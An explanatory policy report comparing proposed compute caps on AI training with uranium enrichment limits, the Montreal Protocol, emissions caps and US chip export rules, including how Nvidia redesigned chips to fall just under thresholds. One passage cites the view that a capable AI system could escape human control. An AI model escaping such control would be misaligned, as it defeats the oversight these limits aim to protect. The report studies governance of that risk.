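# Enforcing hard AI thresholds: the record of export controls, enrichment limits and emissions caps

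## What a hard AI threshold is and which older limits it is compared with

A hard AI threshold is a numerical limit on the development of artificial intelligence above which an activity is illegal or needs a government's permission. Lawmakers and researchers most often propose to limit the amount of computation used to train a model. Several laws already contain such numbers, but a company that crosses one only has to register, publish or report, and may then carry on. Under a hard threshold, the company would have to stop until it got permission. Governments have far more experience with hard limits in other fields. They have capped how far a country may enrich uranium, how much of certain refrigerants it may produce, how much sulfur its power plants may emit and how fast a computer its companies may sell abroad. The record of those limits is the best available evidence on whether a hard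 AI threshold could be enforced.

### Training compute and the chips that supply it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. These adjustments require floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, whereas FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. People write these large totals as powers of ten, which makes big differences look small. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times higher than one of 10^24.

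A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers do this arithmetic on specialized chips, and one of them, Nvidia's H100, has become a standard unit for measuring computing hardware. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same peak performance as one H100, which is about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Real training runs get perhaps half of that. At that rate, a 90-day run needs about 260 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, 2,600 to reach 10^25 and 26,000 to reach 10^26. Compute appeals to regulators largely because it requires hardware on this scale. Twenty-six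 thousand chips fill a large building, draw tens of megawatts and have to come from a supplier.

### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |
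| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours; with revenue above $500 million, also register with the state | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
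| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

None of these laws makes it illegal to train a model because of its size. Under the EU Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", though its developer may try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the market. This is a hard power, but it depends on the Commission's judgment of the risk and has no numerical threshold.

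The 10^26 figure entered American policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and state laws kept it after the order ended. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. The dangers its law addresses include a model that materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has its own law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and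 incident reporting.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule with a hard threshold for AI models. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The department dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, so it was never enforced. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a successor to the RAISE Act, now under discussion in New York, would require independent audits and could limit the computing power AI companies use.

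### What a hard limit would look like

The most detailed draft of a hard limit is a treaty published in November 2025 by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has warned for years that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers would need approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Anyone could train models below 10^22 FLOP freely.

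A third limit, on hardware, bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) together outside monitored facilities. Coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access to the sites that house them.

These limits are strict, with the ban set at a hundredth of the American reporting thresholds and a tenth of the European one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Under the treaty, its developer could not lawfully train it again, though people could go on using it. The case for such a low limit is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could do irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues leave a full discussion of the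 right figures for elsewhere and expect negotiators to change them. Because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, the treaty would also restrict some AI research, which they say is normally a bad idea.

Sixteen H100s running at half of peak performance carry out about 8 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate they need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10^22. The hardware limit therefore protects the ban quite well but hardly protects the approval rule, because a developer with sixteen chips could pass 10^22 with no inspector present. A hundred such sites, with about $50 million in chips, could reach 10^24 in the same two weeks if their owner could link them efficiently, so the treaty also depends on finding such sites.

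Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Their draft is useful here mainly because it is specific enough to test.

### Who asks for enforceable limits, and who objects

In 2026 calls for limits spread to the companies that would have to obey them. On July 28 employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories asked for the means to enforce a limit but did not propose one. As quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately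 pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined legislation but rejected a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Two of its five principles would work as hard limits. One would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. The other, as Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, is a set of capability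 thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up. Government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as an employee.

Neither of these limits is measured in FLOP. A 90-day waiting period is easy to measure, but it starts only when a company has a "significantly more capable" model. Somebody must decide what that means and then notice whether engineers are quietly using the model before the period ends. The embedded evaluators are there partly for that reason. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the 14-day wait is so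 inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless.

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which favors limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that these limits would change over time. A limit relative to human ability would be even harder to express as a number.

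The main objection in Washington comes from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reply to Amodei's plan. Sacks calls it "regulatory capture", with fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" and small firms cannot, and says it does not suit the many small custom models that businesses now build. He had already argued in September that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of government approvals, as *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses a passage in which he argues that regulation should leave existing liability intact and that liability alone is not enough.

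The strength of the complaint about costs depends on where the threshold is set. Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H100, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, so few startups will cross that threshold by accident. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million, which many firms and some universities can afford. Sacks's complaint is therefore reasonable when applied to the MIRI numbers. It will grow stronger if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, because a regulator who wants to keep catching them will have to lower the threshold, and each reduction will cover more of the small developers Sacks has in mind.

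So far the argument has led to no federal law. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and "no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### The older limits

The US export control on AI chips is the closest comparison to a compute limit. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the Commerce Department to sell chips above certain performance levels to China and some other countries. This hard limit is in force, but it restricts only who may buy the chips and doesn't limit what buyers train on them.

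During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on whole computers through a committee known as CoCom, which dissolved in 1994. The Commerce Department ran the American part. From the early 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell computers above a set speed to many destinations, and the government had to keep raising that speed as ordinary machines caught up with it.

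Uranium limits cap the enrichment level, the percentage of the isotope uranium-235, which is 0.7% in nature and about 90% in weapons. The best-known case is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which from January 2016 limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment and a stock of 300 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, measured both, while the governments that had signed the deal and the UN Security Council were responsible for punishing violations.

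The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, caps each country's production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The caps tighten on a schedule, reaching zero for most of the chemicals. National governments enforce the caps with licenses and quotas and report their production and consumption every year. The member countries decide together what to do when a country exceeds its limit.

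Two more cases are limits on air pollution. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. Each plant must hold an allowance for every ton that the instruments in its smokestack record. Limits on car exhaust date from the 1960s in the United States and the early 1970s in Europe. The EPA and its European counterparts approve each car model based largely on a laboratory test.

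### Four tests for a limit

These regimes all set a numerical limit and give someone the job of holding others to it. Whether they worked depended on the answers to four questions, which apply equally to a limit on AI.

An inspector can measure an enrichment level from a sample taken years later, because it is a property of the material. Training compute is the total computation used during training, which can't be reliably determined from the finished model. An inspector who wasn't there during training has to rely on records from the developer or whoever owned the chips.

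The facilities these limits cover differ in how easy they are to hide. A power plant's smokestack is visible for miles, but a workshop full of centrifuges may look like any other industrial building. The data centers used for the largest training runs are easy to spot today, but the sixteen-chip rooms covered by the MIRI draft would not be.

A numerical limit can lose its meaning in two ways. The first is threshold erosion, in which technical progress lets people do below the limit what once required exceeding it, without anyone breaking a rule. The second is measurement gaming, in which people change a product, a test or an account so that the figure complies while what the limit was meant to restrain continues as before. Both chipmakers and carmakers have done this.

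Existing AI laws and the proposals differ greatly in the consequences they set for a breach. New York's maximum fine of $3 million is about 3% of the cost of renting the computing power for a single training run at the threshold. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and, if those failed, have governments disrupt the offending project by other means.

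## Choosing the quantity to cap: how uranium enrichment limits work

A limit on uranium enrichment can cap how far a country enriches its uranium, how much enriched uranium it holds, how many centrifuges it runs or how good those centrifuges are. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped all four, because the arithmetic of enrichment makes a cap on the enrichment level alone much weaker than it looks.

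### The work of enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The two are almost identical chemically, so plants separate them by weight. They turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine adds so little, operators link hundreds or thousands into a cascade, where each machine passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The cascade produces a small stream of enriched uranium and a large stream of depleted waste, known as tails.

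Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number of SWU a job takes depends only on the masses and concentrations that go in and come out, whatever machine does it:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. The value function, V, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so the formula measures how much more separated the isotopes are at the end than at the start.

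Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, at 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the tails. No uranium-235 is lost, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of feed, of which 217 kg ends up as tails. The value function is about 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. With each value multiplied by its mass, the formula gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU. Richer starting material would require much less feed and far fewer SWU.

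| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 69 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

Most of the work comes early because the plant removes most of the unwanted material early. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, the plant has removed about 190 of the 217 kg. The physicist John Holdren finds the same pattern for uranium at 93%, the level weapon designers are said to prefer. By 2025, after the agreement had broken down, Iran had about 440 kg at 60%. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates that producing this stock took some 55,000 SWU and that enriching it to 93% would take only about 1,500 more.

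A country with a large stockpile of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb without approaching a forbidden level. A cap on the enrichment level does little without a limit on the stockpile too.

### How the Iran agreement combined its caps

The American negotiators started with a target for breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from what it is allowed to have. Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks when the talks began, and the negotiators had instructions to extend it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Several combinations of caps could have met that target. For example, Iran could have kept a larger stockpile if it gave up some centrifuges.

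The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) capped enrichment at 3.67% and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kg for fifteen years, counting the stockpile as uranium hexafluoride. Iran had to sell any excess abroad or dilute it to the natural level. Fuel made in Iran was excluded from the count only if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into uranium hexafluoride. For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1. For fifteen years it also gave up uranium metalworking, which is used in later steps toward a weapon, and plutonium separation, the other route to bomb material.

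The one-year figure follows from these numbers. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, as enough for a first bomb. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that from 3.67% to 90% takes about 530 SWU and yields 7.6 kg. The other 20.2 kg would have to come from natural uranium, which would take about 3,890 SWU at 193 SWU per kilogram produced. The total is roughly 4,400 SWU.

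The Washington Institute, a think tank, estimates that each of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges produces 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the middle of that range, 5,060 of them produce about 4,400 SWU a year, so the job takes twelve months. It takes ten and a half months at the top of the range and fourteen at the bottom. Loosening one cap at a time, while keeping everything else as agreed, shows how much each cap contributed.

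| What changes | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months |
| Iran may store as much 3.67% uranium as it likes | 5.2 months |
| Iran may run 18,000 IR-1s, about the number it had installed before the agreement | 3.4 months |
| The 5,060 machines produce 4 SWU a year each | 2.6 months |
| The permitted stock is at 20% instead of 3.67% | 1.4 months |
| The 5,060 machines produce 8 SWU a year each | 1.3 months |

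Published estimates of breakout time agree closely. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives one year with 5,060 centrifuges and 6.8 months with 9,000. All such breakout figures cover only the time needed to produce the uranium. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for turning it into a weapon. The breakout figures also assume that Iran would use every centrifuge and every kilogram of uranium it had, in plain view of inspectors. A breakout using only secret sites would be much slower, though harder to detect.

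The two rows about better machines matter most for AI. Iran had already built better centrifuges. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates two later models at 3 to 5 SWU a year, and Holdren puts the newest at 6 to 10. A typical Western commercial machine has a capacity of about 50, so roughly ninety of those could replace all 5,060 IR-1s. A cap on the number of centrifuges that didn't specify the model would barely have limited Iran's enrichment capacity.

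For that reason the JCPOA also capped research. Iran could test only named models in small numbers, such as one IR-5 and up to ten IR-4s linked together. For the most advanced models under test, it had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together and nobody could draw off the product. Tests of up to thirty IR-6s or IR-8s could begin only after eight and a half years. Iran remained free to design new centrifuges on computers, including at universities, but for ten years it needed approval from a joint commission before building a prototype. The negotiators placed this restriction at the point where Iran would have to make an object, which an inspector could find and count.

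These research limits expired before the caps on enrichment level and stockpile. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington group that studies nuclear programs, read Iran's confidential plan for the later years and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year thirteen, with Iran still capped at 3.67% and 300 kg. By the arithmetic above, a four-month breakout requires about 13,000 SWU a year, three times the original capacity.

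The caps were also far below what a nuclear power industry needs. By Holdren's figures, one large reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, so 5,060 IR-1s could supply about 3% of its fuel. A plant big enough to supply all of it could instead enrich uranium for more than two dozen bombs a year, so no cap on capacity could have allowed Iran a self-sufficient power industry and also kept it a year from a bomb. Iran could accept such low caps partly because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor.

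### Why 20% is a legal line

International rules classify uranium enriched to less than 20% as "low-enriched" and uranium at 20% or above as "highly enriched", which faces much stricter controls. No abrupt physical change occurs at 20%. Going from 19.75% to 20% takes about a thousandth of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, and the amount needed for a weapon also changes gradually with enrichment. Uranium at the 3 to 5% used in ordinary reactor fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction in any quantity, but where to set the limit between that level and 90% is a matter of choice.

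Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) traced in *Science* how the United States chose its enrichment limit. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the country's nuclear agency, used studies from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to conclude that uranium enriched to less than 10% was useless for weapons in any quantity. Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could be used if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports up to 20%, partly because reactors running on less enriched fuel cost more, but it kept each shipment below the amount that would matter for a weapon. The original limit therefore covered both enrichment and quantity. In the 1960s the commission wrote domestic security rules that exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20%, for reasons that are still classified. The exemption did little harm while only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts.

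Companies now want to build power reactors that each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of high-assay low-enriched uranium, and most designers have chosen an enrichment of 19.75%, just under the 20% limit. Kemp and colleagues argue that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon and that one such reactor might hold enough for one. They asked the weapons laboratories for a new study and proposed a limit of 10 to 12% for power reactor fuel.

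Nuclear scientists Cosgrove and Read (2024) replied in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the case rested on a simple formula for explosive yield, used far outside the conditions for which physicists derived it. They also objected to the treatment of costs. Kemp and colleagues had expected "only modest economic consequences", citing the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors, but a 12% limit would rule out uranium fuel for all fast reactors, whose designers might then turn to plutonium. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, added that research reactors had used high-assay low-enriched uranium for sixty years with no evidence of diversion, and that the United States should not move an international line alone.

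The public evidence cannot settle how hard such a weapon would be to build, because the relevant calculations are secret. Holdren calls a weapon at 20% theoretically possible but hardly practical. The critics' point about cost is strong, and Kemp and colleagues gave it one sentence. Kemp and colleagues have a stronger case about quantity. A rule that ignores quantity made sense for a research reactor with a few kilograms of fuel, but it makes much less sense for a power reactor with several tons. Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, accepted in a letter to *Science* (Hruby, 2025) that the risk depends on the amount and form of the fuel and the type of reactor as well as the enrichment level. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) has since proposed the highest level of protection for any store with about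 20 kg or more of uranium-235. This would restore something like the two-part rule of 1954.

### Training compute as the thing to cap

Training compute is more like separative work than an enrichment level. Both measure effort, which accumulates as specialized machines run for weeks or months. A chip's speed in FLOP/s corresponds to a centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year.

A regulator can calculate a breakout time for a data center too. One with 100,000 H100s running at half of peak performance carries out 5 × 10^19 operations per second. It would need 23 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the American reporting threshold, and less than six hours to reach 10^24, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. Several companies already own more computing power than this. They use much of it to serve customers, but the same chips can also train models. As with Iran's centrifuges, a cap on capacity tight enough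 to give a long warning would shut down most of the lawful industry. The MIRI draft relies instead on monitoring, and inspectors would have to detect a violation at a data center this size within hours.

Separative work (SWU) and training compute (FLOP) both measure effort, but the effort needed for a dangerous result is fixed only for uranium. Producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural feed, with 0.3% tails, always takes 193 SWU. Better centrifuges deliver those units faster but don't reduce the number needed, whereas better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given capability. The JCPOA's negotiators therefore had to contain only improvements in machine speed, while a compute limit has to deal with both faster machines and a steady fall in the amount of computation required.

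Progress in training methods is also harder to stop at the prototype stage than progress in centrifuges. A new centrifuge has to be physically built before it is useful, while a new training method is entirely software. Researchers need chips to test the method, but a small test looks much like any other computing job. The JCPOA did not restrict computer work on new centrifuge designs, but a ban on research into training methods would have to start by restricting computer work.

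No one knows the AI equivalent of the 25 kg figure for uranium either. Physicists can calculate the critical mass of uranium at a given enrichment and check it by experiment. No theory gives the number of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous, and that number must depend on what the model learns. President Biden's executive order reflected this by setting a separate, much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Iran negotiators could start from a year's warning and work back to 5,060 centrifuges because they knew every conversion involved. Someone setting a compute limit has to guess the most important conversion, from FLOP to dangerous capability.

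Against all this, training compute does share one useful property with enrichment. It needs scarce, expensive hardware that few companies can make.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Critics doubt that the hardware is scarce enough. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips nearly meet that condition today, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But the article predicts that Chinese firms will eventually catch up. Smugglers already get around the export controls, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

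Uranium is less exclusive than this contrast suggests. The ore turned out to be more abundant than planners predicted, as Kemp and colleagues point out. Enriching it is the hard part, and Pakistan and Iran both learned how. The nuclear regime therefore also depends on a technical lead that other countries can close, but the regime has still slowed them down. The argument about algorithms is harder to answer, because nothing comparable ever happened with uranium.

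Another objection is that models can be copied. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that bombs and large models both need finite physical inputs and that governments can control compute, but they doubt that control would last once a model exists. Reactors and centrifuges are conspicuous when they cross a border, whereas anyone can copy a model that its developer has released. A breach is therefore harder to reverse. Under the JCPOA, Iran could reverse an excess of enriched uranium by shipping it out or diluting it. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a limit on training has to prevent the first breach.

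Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes that the nuclear lines are hard. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most nuclear crises came from disagreement about where the line was, and that governments drew it through years of legal and technical bargaining. The history of the 20% line supports her view. Even so, an inspector learns something more important from finding 90% enriched uranium in a country that claims to be making reactor fuel than from finding a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which shows only that the run was large.

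How much that matters depends on what the limit is for. If the fear is misuse, a compute cap blocks beneficial systems along with harmful ones. If the fear is that any sufficiently capable system could escape human control, as MIRI's researchers believe, the developer's purpose is irrelevant and size is a reasonable measure. The purpose of the limit also decides the force of AI Frontiers' last objection, that a country either has the bomb or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. The article concedes that superintelligence might create a sudden, lasting advantage, but regards this as unproven. Supporters of a hard limit want one mainly because they take that possibility seriously, and nuclear history cannot show whether they are right.

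Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, makes the best case for learning from it anyway. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; today nine do. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Robichaud advises regulators to look for the choke point, which was enriched uranium and plutonium for the bomb and is probably computing power for AI, since large server clusters can be located and observed. He acknowledges that nuclear inspectors know which activities are dangerous, while there is no such agreement about AI. He also attributes much of the low number of nuclear states to governments that could have built a bomb and decided against it, so that number is only partly evidence that technical limits work.

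Robichaud also advises against despairing over weak early rules. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1968, inspections were poor and many countries had not joined. Governments took about three decades to strengthen the system, spurred by India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. They had that time partly because the separative work needed to make a bomb stayed the same. A limit on training compute that stayed in place for thirty years while governments improved inspections would be restraining something quite different by the end.

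## Writing the limit: chips redesigned to fit export thresholds

Since 2022, the United States has twice published numerical limits on the AI chips that companies may sell to China, and both times Nvidia released new chips that fell just below them. The wording of each limit largely determined which features Nvidia cut.

### The 2022 rule and its two tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first limit on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license for China if its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and its processing score was at least 4,800. Both conditions had to be met, and officials would normally refuse the license. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed.

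Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying the rate by the bit length cancels the difference. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800.

Both limits closely match Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI models at the time, which scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 GB/s. Link speed matters because developers spread a large training run across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results and sit idle when the links are slow. The link test also exempted gaming cards, which are fast but have no such links.

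A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one, and slowing the links was easier. A month after the rule, it was offering the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links too and sold the modified chip as the H800, which scores 15,832, more than three times the limit.

The Chinese chip designer Biren lowered the published link speed of its BR100 from 640 to 576 GB/s, apparently so that TSMC in Taiwan could keep making it. The published figure mattered legally because the bureau took a chip's speed to be the highest its maker claimed "in a manual or brochure". But the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the forbidden link speed, so Nvidia could not comply by slowing the links with software that customers might remove.

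DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1, in about two months. To cope with the chips' slower links, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip to manage communication, which left fewer for computation. V3 still came close to the best American models of its day. The bureau had said it wanted to limit China's ability to "further develop AI", but its rule allowed exports of a chip nearly as good for that purpose as the one it blocked.

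### The 2023 rule: total processing performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test a year later. It also gave the processing score a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tighter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An A100 can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

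The 2023 definition removed an ambiguity in the 2022 rule, in which the bureau had set the bit length by the longest input or output of an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading would have doubled the A100's score to 9,984. The new definition counts only the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. It also uses the chip's speed on ordinary tables of numbers, rather than the doubled figure that chipmakers often advertise, which applies only when half the entries are zero.

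A company could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by replacing one powerful chip with several small ones, each scoring below 4,800, and linking them inside a single package. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. An H100 has 814 square millimeters of silicon and a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut that design into seven equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 2,260, but the density would still be 19.4 and each piece would need a license. Nvidia would have to cut it into ten pieces to bring each one's TPP below 1,600, where the density test no longer applies.

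| TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data center chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License required, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | License required, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 5.91 | Exporter must notify the bureau first |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 to 5.91 | Exporter must notify the bureau first |
| All other combinations | | Neither |

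Under the new notification band, an exporter had to tell the bureau about a planned sale and wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to require a license. The bureau was more lenient with chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Those with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt, and those above it needed only a notification.

### How the H20 fitted under the limits

Nvidia responded with three data center chips, each just under a different threshold in the table. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which notification would have applied, and a density of 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. The L20 has a density of 3.14, just under the same limit. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just under 1,600. Nvidia also replaced its best gaming card in China, the RTX 4090, with a version whose TPP is about 4,700 instead of 5,285.

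These are the main data center chips in the dispute, with figures calculated from Nvidia's data sheets. All speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Density | Link speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
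| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

The H20 is essentially an H100 with 85% of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Nvidia kept the full-size die, which wastes silicon but lowers the chip's performance density. The 2023 rule limited training much more effectively than the first one. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 26,000 H100s would take about 174,000 H20s.

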